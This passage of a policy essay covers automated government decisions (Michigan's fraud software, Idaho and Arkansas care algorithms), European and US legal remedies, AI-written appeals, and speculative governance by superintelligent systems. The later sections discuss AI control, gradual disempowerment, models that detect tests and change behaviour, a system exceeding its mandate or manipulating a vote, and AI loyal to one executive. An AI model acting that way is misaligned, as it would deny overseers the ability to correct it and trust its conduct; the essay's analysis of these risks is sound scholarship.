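The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the software was finding fraud too often. A month later the federal labour department told her that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules.

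The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement of a federal lawsuit. The agency agreed to have trained staff review every potential fraud case, to send findings by post as well as email, and not to collect money while an appeal was pending. These promises addressed the first and last steps, where things had gone wrong for Broe and Bauserman.

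The agency also refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people. In February 2019, more than three years after the software had stopped accusing people, it was still looking for roughly 500 others who were owed refunds (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

A refund did not make up for a lost home or a bankruptcy. On 9 September 2015, Bauserman had sued for damages on behalf of everyone affected. The agency argued first that the claims were late and then that the state's constitution gave no right to damages. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless another adequate remedy exists. The state settled for $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*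 (2024) records the final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the agency had wrongly accused shared the money. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard. Michigan Public (2022) reported that it also excluded people whose money the agency had first taken before a cut-off date. Karl Williams, one of the original claimants, had already lost his case because he missed a six-month deadline for claims against the state. Such deadlines are especially hard on people who learn late what happened to them.

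The promise about collection did not resolve the problem either. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a separate $55 million fund for workers whom the agency had ordered to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals.

### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's software was much simpler than the models that worry Danaher, but the people whose budgets it set still could not contest it. The state gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home so they don't have to live in an institution. An assessor visits them and fills in a form, and software calculates the budget from the answers. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments of the same kind, according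 to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). Anyone could have followed the arithmetic, but the state called the formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the claimants' lawyers.

After the state cut many budgets in 2011, claimants sued in January 2012. The programme had about 3,600 participants, and the court found faults at several steps of a challenge:

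- The notices did not explain why a budget had fallen. The court rejected two new versions that the state proposed.
- If the state refused services and someone appealed, the hearing officer could confirm the refusal or send it back for another look but could not change the budget.
- The state had abolished an earlier stage at which staff reconsidered the software's figure. When that stage existed, 62% of the budgets that went through it rose.

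The formula was also based on poor data. The state began with 3,512 records, but the software could use only 733 because so many contained errors or gaps. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Officials knew they should recalibrate the formula every year but did not. One manager estimated that it gave too little to about 15% of participants, or some 540 people. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court answered that "averages do not negate specifics".

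The court blocked the cuts until the state could produce proper notices. When it extended this order to everyone in the programme, people recovered more than 16 million dollars of assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. In 2016 the court struck down the formula, and the state agreed to develop a new one. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Declaratory Judgment* (2019) lists what claimants may inspect, including the methods, software and data behind the formula.

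Idaho then considered an assessment tool whose publisher does not let claimants see the manual. In 2023 a judge ruled that withholding the manual from them even during an appeal "defies logic" (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders. A year later, almost 14 years after the lawsuit began, Idaho still had no new system.

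The claimants accuse the state of stalling, and the state blames unforeseen problems, according to a later decision by the US District Court for the District of Idaho. A document given to a Senate committee and published by the Idaho Legislature (2026) says the state was about to introduce a new model in June 2022 when the claimants' lawyers raised further objections. The early order blocking cuts has mattered more to the claimants than their final victory, because it protected their care during the dispute.

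In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help disabled people received with tasks such as bathing and dressing. In January 2016 the state gave this decision to an algorithm. Most people's care fell from about eight hours a day to five, their lawyer said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. That November a federal judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change. The case affected more than 7,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).

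Seven of them sued in a state court over how the state had adopted the new method. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in November 2017 (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017)). On 14 May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later he had to order it to stop again, and he told its lawyers to explain why he should not hold the department in contempt (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018)). By then the algorithm had been setting people's hours for more than two years.

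### What European law secures

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Governments will usually rely on the last exception, and the authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice takes these to include human intervention, a chance for people to give their view and a way to contest the decision.

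In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the court narrowed the loophole that Green had criticised, in which a clerk approves everything so that no decision is "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that refused someone a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, even though the lender was unable to.

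The same reasoning would help the tenant if a clerk had two minutes to review her flag and nearly always followed it. It would help her less if the clerk rejected half of all flags. It may not help at all if the flag led only to an investigation, since she would have to show that being investigated affected her significantly.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns the second step. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. A complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation, though it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court,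 which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Under this rule, Idaho could not have simply refused all disclosure.

The GDPR also lets the tenant get a copy of her data, so she could find the wrong rent record. But the person who intervenes may work for the agency that made the mistake. She needs a court or tribunal under national law for an independent decision, and that law determines whether her payments continue while she waits.

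Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses, because it applies even when an official makes the final decision. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the body using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 also requires that body to tell people it is using such a system on them. Neither article entitles the tenant to the underlying evidence, an independent decision or her money back. She also probably could not use Article 86 before the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

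### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as something close to property and required a hearing before a state ended them. The state had to notify recipients of its reasons, let them answer the evidence and have an impartial person decide.

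*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirement more flexible. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government. Under this test, the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. The test also makes error rates matter in American law, and 85% of the software's unappealed fraud findings were wrong. A posted letter and a few minutes of a trained official's time would have been cheap protection for people who had just lost their jobs.

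A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that people already had a clearly established right to a hearing before losing benefits and tax refunds to MiDAS. This matters because American officials are usually immune from damages claims unless they broke clearly established law. In another fraud case, summarised in Midpage's *Willie Ousley v. Comm'r*, the Social Security Administration excluded doctors' reports because its inspector general suspected fraud. The court held that claimants must have a chance to rebut the allegation before a neutral person.

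But the officials who ran MiDAS paid no damages. The trial court refused to let the claimants sue as a class, and by 2023 only four remained. The Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023) that the two supervisors still in the case had not violated clearly established law, because the state had offered these claimants several protections before it ended any benefits.

The table compares what the three bodies of law give a claimant at each step.

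| Step | GDPR (solely automated decisions) | AI Act (high-risk systems) | US due process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That software decided | That the agency uses the system | That the state is acting, but not that software took part |
| Reasons | How the software used her data | The system's role and the main grounds | Enough to answer the case against her |
| Evidence | A copy of her own data | Not covered | Usually the evidence against her |
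| Independent decider | A person, who may work for the agency | Not covered | Someone impartial |
| Power to reverse | A right to contest, with details left to national law | Not covered | Implied by the right to a real hearing |
| Remedy | Compensation for breaches of the GDPR | Not covered | Court orders, but money is harder to get |

European law gives claimants stronger rights to learn what the software did, while American law gives them stronger rights to a hearing. Even a claimant with both might not get relief before the rent is due.

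### Registers before rights

A public register of AI systems can help with the first step, since people can't ask about a system they have never heard of. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study from November 2026, finds that North Carolina has been quicker to list its systems than to let people challenge them. The study draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and 49 documents from 19 American states.

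North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI and notify people it may affect, but the document that imposes the duty to notify also makes it unenforceable against the state. The remaining measures are recommendations with target dates, such as a way to give feedback by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefit decisions by March 2027. A claimant can still use the ordinary appeal, which goes through a county hearing, a state hearing and then a court, but she has little reason to question what the AI did if she doesn't know it was involved.

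Inventories of AI systems come first because a governor can demand one by executive order and existing offices can compile it, while a right that people can enforce in court usually needs a legislature, and a complaints process needs staff. Inventories also seem to last longer. The US government has required them of its agencies since 2020. A 2024 memorandum also required agencies to tell people about AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept appeals and human oversight.

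The study warns that registers may make people trust a government's AI before they can challenge it, and that legislators may then think the problem is solved. It has not yet tested this prediction, and its detailed evidence comes from one state. It also acknowledges that the EU put rights into legislation, though the EU then deferred some of them. Colorado's new law, in force from January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

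*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government even to disclose its own algorithmic systems. Only 28 have independent oversight bodies.

### Appeals written by AI

An AI agent can now do much of the work that puts people off appealing. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, asked one whether his house was in a fair band for council tax, a British property tax. It replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and proposed next steps. He stopped it there, but estimates in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that an appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12 pence. He argues that many public services stay affordable only because slow and confusing procedures deter people with good claims, and that AI agents will remove this obstacle.

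Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, calls the result "agentic flooding". According to Loosemore, his dashboard shows that British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared. Loosemore says only that such increases "might be attributed" to AI, and that caution is justified. The rise came before AI agents were widely available at the end of 2025, so agents filing appeals by themselves cannot have caused it. Chatbots may have helped people write better letters, but disability claims also rose after the Covid pandemic, and appeals had been unusually low during it.

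The total number of appeals is not enough to tell these causes apart. Suppose a government refuses 200,000 claims a year and people appeal against 10% of the refusals, making 20,000 appeals. Appeals could rise 60% to 32,000 because the government now refuses 320,000 claims and people still appeal against 10%, or because refusals have stayed the same and people now appeal against 16%. Only the second would suggest that AI was the cause, and even then worse decisions or more help from charities could explain it. A better test would compare similar claimants with and without access to the AI tools. If AI mostly produced hopeless appeals, the share that succeed should fall.

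A flood of appeals could do some good. If everyone MiDAS accused had appealed, the agency could hardly have handled the nearly 68,000 cases, but it would have discovered its mistake within weeks. When appealing is easy, an agency can no longer benefit from people giving up. But easier appeals can't help someone like Broe who never sees the notice, and a chatbot that invents a rule or a date may damage a good case.

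### Letting AI decide appeals

If machines write the appeals, agencies will want machines to answer them. The best argument for this is that it could reduce delay. Bauserman waited almost ten months for someone to accept what his documents showed, and software might have compared them with his employer's records in minutes. Even a wise judge is little help to a person without an income if nobody reads the appeal for a year. An AI reviewer could also detect that 300 appeals concern the same faulty record, which 20 judges hearing 15 cases each might miss.

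One objection to machine review of appeals is that the reviewer may not be independent, because, like a machine auditor, it may share the first system's blind spots. Hearings also bring out new facts. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions, and the agency explained that hearings often produced information it had not had before. A judge can ask a nervous claimant a question she didn't know she needed to answer. A judge can also find a rule unlawful, while software built to apply that rule will confirm every debt it produces.

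Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe a single mother whose appeal sends her from one automated system to another while her rent falls due. Her case shows what goes wrong if no machine in the chain has the authority to pay her, and they regard such cases as part of a documented pattern. Writing in the Mail & Guardian, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, who wants governments to adopt AI faster, argues that people must be able to get a human review in person, without having to use a smartphone or the portal that caused the problem.

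Both sides could accept a rule that lets AI grant an appeal but never refuse one. Suppose 10,000 people appeal and 6,000 of them are right. An AI reviewer recognises 70% of the good appeals and wrongly grants 5% of the others. It would immediately pay 4,200 people what they are owed and overpay 200 others, leaving human judges with 5,600 cases instead of 10,000. If it could also refuse appeals, the 1,800 people whose good cases it missed would lose. If it can only grant them, any blind spots it shares with the first system mostly create more work for the judges.

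Besides causing the 200 overpayments, the rule might lead judges to assume that appeals are weak, because they would know that the software had declined to grant each one they saw. In the example, about a third of the remaining appeals (1,800 of 5,600) are good. The agency could reduce this problem by sending judges some randomly chosen appeals before the software has looked at them, without telling the judges which ones.

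### One case or the whole system

Winning her own appeal is the quickest way for the tenant to get her rent paid, but it may change nothing for anyone else. An agency can correct the cases of people who complain and leave the software as it is, much as the Australian government went on averaging incomes after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the practice. Someone has to challenge the system itself, through a court, an auditor or elected politicians.

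Courts can give binding orders, but they tend to rule on procedure. The Arkansas judge barred the algorithm only until the state adopted it properly, so the state could try again with the same one. He also could not simply restore the old arrangement. A federal official wrote to the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" to set people's hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A lawsuit over a whole system also needs claimants who can persist for years and lawyers who can afford to wait for payment. In Idaho the court awarded the lawyers $400,234 for four years' work before the case was over, because further delay would discourage such lawsuits.

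Auditors can examine decisions without waiting for a complaint, so audits suit systems whose victims do not know that something has gone wrong or think it is their own fault. Michigan's review of unappealed cases corrected about nine times as many fraud findings as the appeals process had considered. However, auditors usually cannot order an agency to pay, and a review run by the agency itself depends on its willingness to find its own mistakes.

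Elections are the weakest route for most claimants. The Michigan review covered 49,910 people in a state of about ten million, and voters who have never claimed a benefit may like the savings. Pressure between elections can do more. After disabled people in Arkansas protested to their legislators, two committees recommended rejecting the rules for the algorithm. Another panel approved them, but one of its members told the protesters that their "intense pressure" had led the legislature to note that this was not the system it wanted. Legislators can also take back what claimants have won. News From The States reported that a 2026 Idaho bill would undo part of a pay rise for care providers, and that some lawmakers say they approved the rise partly for the new budget tool, which never arrived.

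A legislature could connect the two kinds of challenge by requiring an agency to recheck similar cases whenever an appeal exposes a fault they may share. If the tenant's rent record was wrong because someone loaded a landlord's file with the flat numbers in the wrong order, the agency would have to check every flat in that file and pay the tenants who never appealed. Michigan eventually did this for 62,784 cases, but did not finish until two years after it switched the software off.

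## When the governing machines are more capable than the governed

Michigan could correct its fraud findings because an official who opened a file could see that the software was wrong. Appeals, audits and planted faults all depend on someone being able to recognize such errors. In the hardest speculative case, the machines understand public problems so much better than people do that neither citizens nor officials can judge their work.

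### Rost's six requirements

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. The head of a central bank may know far more than a voter, but a determined voter could follow her reasoning or find an economist who can. Rost sets six requirements for any authority and tests each against an existing institution. He then applies all six to a superintelligent authority, one far more capable than any person or institution across a broad range of government work.

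| Requirement | What the authority must do | Existing case | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Justify its power with reasons citizens can assess | A secret risk score in American sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Show its conduct, answer for it and face consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction and shutdown | Dictators of the Roman republic | Depends on technical progress |
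| Non-domination | Have no uncontrolled power to interfere | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decide only what lower levels cannot handle | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Break down without taking everything else with it | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

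A proposal that fails any one of the six requirements is inadequate under this test, though Rost accepts that real institutions don't meet all six perfectly. Central banks do well on accountability because they publish minutes, their heads testify to the legislature, and politicians choose those heads' successors. Legislators who cannot follow a bank's forecasts can still see whether inflation is on target.

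Rome gave its dictators full powers in an emergency, but for six months at most. Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. In Rost's view, such arrangements worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else and lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused.

The superintelligent authority in the test has a defined job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and ordinary governments handle everything else. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job, so bad intentions do not explain the failures.

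Suppose four countries that share a river let such a system decide who may take water and when, and it orders a farmer to leave her fields dry for a summer. She may be unable to learn why because nobody has the tools to read the system's reasoning, in which case research may eventually supply those tools. Rost is more concerned about reasoning that people could not follow even if they had all of it. The countries could make the system reason only in ways people understand, but they would then lose the advantage they chose it for. Non-domination is equally hard to restore. People usually curb an institution that has too much power by replacing its officials or restricting its mandate, but here the power comes from the gap in ability between the system and the people it governs.

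Design could do more for subsidiarity and resilience. Courts could enforce the limits of the system's mandate. Several systems with different objectives could check one another, so that one fault would not ruin the whole river. If the systems were too alike, they would tend to make the same errors, and much of that benefit would be lost.

Accountability and corrigibility would also be on the list of failures, except that technical progress might make them possible. People would have to learn to interpret such systems and to build machines that accept limits they could overcome. Nobody has yet shown how to do either at that level of ability.

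### Why the checks fail together

In an ordinary institution, one check can fail while the others hold. A secretive central bank still has to face the legislature, and its head can still lose her job. The farmer's protections all fail at once, because each needs somebody who can evaluate the system's work independently. On paper she still has a right to reasons, a parliamentary inquiry and an appeal, but she will not understand the reasons, parliament's experts cannot tell whether the dry summer prevented a worse drought, and the judges cannot tell whether the order was arbitrary.

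Raz's theory offers a possible solution, since people can rely on an authority's record without following its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy but sees two obstacles. The system changes the river, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It may also predict and influence the measures people use to judge it. If the four countries measure success by crop yields, the system might raise yields by draining a wetland that no one thought to measure, and only the system might have data on the loss.

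Rost takes his requirements from democratic theory, which invites the objection that he built the answer into the test. He replies that a rigged test would have failed every existing institution too, whereas his gave mixed results. That is a fair defence of the framework as a whole, but a weaker one of the result on legitimacy. He requires reasons that citizens can assess, and they probably cannot assess the reasons of the authority he describes, so it fails almost by definition. His finding that several safeguards depend on one ability is more useful, because a government can learn from it what to preserve.

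### Why a kind ruler can still dominate

The requirement of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors the person does not want to use. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one. A person who gets through only because the doorkeeper lets her is under what he calls standby control. *Just freedom*, a Prospect interview with Pettit, traces the idea to the Roman *dominus*, the master who held power over women, children and slaves.

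The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone. The slave may learn to read his master's moods and suffer even less interference, but it would be strange to say he is becoming freer. To free him, somebody has to limit the master's power, and improving the master's character won't do it. Like Asimov's well-meaning Machines, the river system would be in the master's position if it treated the farmer perfectly but could dry out her fields at will.

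An institution can have discretion without dominating people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as it answers for how it pursues publicly known goals. Some philosophers think effective, well-known rules are enough to bring power under control, while others, including Pettit, want the people affected to have control themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for the key tonight, Bob can refuse without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

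This disagreement matters for machines because engineers might one day build a river system that physically cannot cut a farm's supply below a published minimum. That rule would control part of the system's power, even if nobody understood the rest. On Pettit's view, the farmers would also need a share in setting the minimum and the ability to change it.

Some critics think non-domination is only a more obscure name for being securely left alone. If they are right, the farmer would be free under a machine that was certain never to harm her. Pettit answers that she would still have a master. Others point out that children live under their parents' power and are better off for it. That comparison should not reassure adults much, because children grow up, while the gap between the farmer and the machine would probably widen.

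For Pettit, domination requires another agent, whether a person or an organisation, who controls the choice. If the river system is only a mechanism, it is more like a drought than a master, and the people who can direct it dominate the farmer.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The four countries in the river example set up a superior authority on purpose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their states without any such decision, and without any machine seeking power. For states, the argument runs as follows:

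1. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need their work, taxes, military service and willingness to obey.
2. AI could supply much of what states now get from citizens.
3. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to serve them.
4. Votes and protests then count for less too, because politicians lean on AI for advice and the state can predict and prevent unrest.

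Some invented figures show how the third step might work. A government raises 300 billion euros a year from workers and 100 billion from other sources. If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses 30 billion, or 7.5% of its revenue. Years later, AI companies pay 580 billion in taxes and workers pay 20 billion. A tenth of workers striking or emigrating would then cost the government 2 billion, or about 0.3% of its revenue.

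Rulers depend on security forces as much as on money. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising his police and soldiers, and any of them may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both limits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would still have reasons to adopt them, because rival states will and machines are cheaper and more predictable than officials.

Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is a better example of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle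 to keep even basic freedoms.

Norway is a counterexample, with a large oil income and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil and it still needs its workers. Pensioners are another, since they do little paid work and governments court them for their votes. But they live in states that still need everyone else, so their success does not show that votes would be enough in a state that needed hardly anyone.

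*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The criticism has some merit, because a society whose economy and institutions were failing might also stop producing better AI, which would make full disempowerment less likely. But a state could become much less dependent on its citizens well before they were fully disempowered.

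The obvious remedies can make the problem worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can meet their basic needs, but they depend on the state while the state depends on AI companies. *Position* proposes that governments tax AI by the token before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could fund those payments, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue.

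### Too much state or too little

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier do not assume that AI strengthens the state. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between the despotic Leviathan, a state too strong for society to restrain, and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. Acemoglu and Robinson's examples include China for the first and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the second, according to *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026).

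A state could become despotic just by enforcing all its laws. Many rules are tolerable only because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions. Cheap AI analysis of camera footage could make it possible to hold people to the same standard, which Bullock and colleagues think would seem draconian. They also see a benefit, since strict enforcement would expose bad laws and push legislatures to change them.

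The state could instead lose control if companies, citizens and criminals adopt AI faster than officials do. People could use it to create false identities or financial structures too complex for a tax office to trace, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than any agency can follow. Better software alone would not fix this. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model correctly identified bogus companies, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results. In *AI and Leviathan Part III*, an earlier essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond expects slow governments to break up or shrink to a few core functions unless they adapt. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that moving too fast without safeguards invites AI surveillance.

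A country can have both problems at once. The US tax authority has audited many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for its software. Audits of the rich are harder to automate. More capable AI may narrow this difference, as Bullock and colleagues hope, but the rich will have it too.

### A few people at the controls

Bullock and colleagues think the concentration of control may be the most important danger inside government. If people can control powerful AI systems and nobody deliberately divides that control, very few people will end up making the decisions. This can happen even if the systems are not superintelligent, as long as they do what they are told.

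In a hypothetical country, a president and five advisers direct the AI agents that run the ministries, the police and the audit office. The country still has elections, a parliament and courts. When the police agents arrest an opposition organiser, a parliamentary committee summons the president. She gives a fluent explanation written by her agents and backed by records they keep. She has supplied information, the committee has debated it with her, and it can pass judgement, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. But the committee has no independent evidence, and if it votes to remove her, the police agents that would have to enforce the vote take orders from her.

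Robodebt came to light partly because lawyers, tribunal members and an employee objected. A fully automated department would have few such people. Governments may even see this as an advantage since, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI systems that stay under control don't build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction. Corrigibility therefore protects citizens only if the right people can correct the machines, because a machine that always obeys the president is fully corrigible from her point of view.

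The people who control the machines might also work for a company. The Ash Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, objected that the choice to develop AGI lay with "a few people at very few companies". An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence describes one company getting so far ahead that the police and army depend entirely on its AI. If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. The scenario requires AI to speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. AGI could also concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, which Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, treats as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very harmful outcome.

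*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and companies, and dividing authority so that each checks the others. Dividing authority would help restrain a president with an obedient machine. But treating the machine as a separate power could make her harder to restrain, since she might blame it for what she had ordered. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* argues that AI can also spread power. For example, a legislator with her own trustworthy AI tool would depend less on lobbyists to draft her bills.

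### How weaker people might keep control

People already depend on experts they cannot check, as Danaher admits. A patient cannot judge her surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, the hospital can count deaths, and a court can hear expert witnesses. So not every citizen needs to understand an authority, but it seems that somebody independent must be able to, and in Rost's case nobody can.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, though. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 is right. Engineers could check that a plan for the river gives every farm its legal minimum and uses no more water than there is, even if they could not have devised it. Confirming that no fairer plan existed would be much harder. Rost acknowledges that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, and suggests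 limiting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge the results. The four countries could go further and refuse to carry out any order without a proof their engineers can check. That would restore a good deal of accountability, but only for requirements somebody had thought to write down.

Keeping the machine's powers narrow is hard because success creates pressure to extend them. Rost expects legislatures to hand over new areas voluntarily after seeing good results. In a crisis, the machine might exceed its mandate and earn the public's gratitude. Its area of responsibility also has no clear boundary, since managing a river affects farming, and farming affects trade. He suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries.

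A right to object may not be enough. In 2012, the European Commission withdrew a draft EU law on collective action after twelve national parliaments objected, but it said it did so because the draft lacked support among member governments. The Commission could legally have gone ahead despite the objections.

Revoking a power may be the most practical of these protections, because stopping a system takes less understanding than judging it. A passenger can tell a taxi driver to pull over without knowing how to drive. Suppose the river system's mandate ended every two years unless all four parliaments voted to renew it. The farmers' representatives could then end it without winning an argument with it. This would partly satisfy Pettit, because somebody would control the doorkeeper. But the countries would have to keep enough staff to run the river themselves. The system would also have to be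 unable to manipulate the vote, and a system that understands people far better than they understand it might be able to manipulate them without breaking any rule.

### What is already true and what is still a forecast

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a companion paper, applies the same six requirements to six existing ways of governing AI and shows that some of the strain is already visible. American sentencing tools strain legitimacy and non-domination even though they are simple statistical models, but a legal duty to disclose how they work would solve much of the problem. The American regulator of medical devices scores well on accountability because it can assess most of the AI it approves and can withdraw products. Disclosure helps less with the most capable models, because they can detect a test and change their behaviour.

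Across the six cases, legitimacy and non-domination came under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Rost made all the ratings himself. The most capable systems also had the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he cannot say whether capability or weak oversight caused the strain.

The table sets out how far the main premises of these arguments hold in late 2026.

| Premise | Position now |
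|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at some intellectual work | True in many fields |
| People need AI to check AI | True where there are too many records to read |
| Models can tell a test from real use | True of some leading models |
| Nobody can fully explain how a system reached a result | True of the most capable models, though people can often check the result |
| AI governs better than any human institution | Forecast |
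| States live mainly on AI revenue | Forecast |
| Police forces and armies can do without people | Forecast |
| One company is far ahead of all the others | Forecast, since the leading companies are still close together |

The premises that already hold make oversight harder, and if the forecasts came true, people would lose the means to insist on it. A government could watch for signs that this is happening. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. A parliament could also ask each year what share of public revenue comes from people's work, and how many police operations could go ahead if every officer refused to take part.
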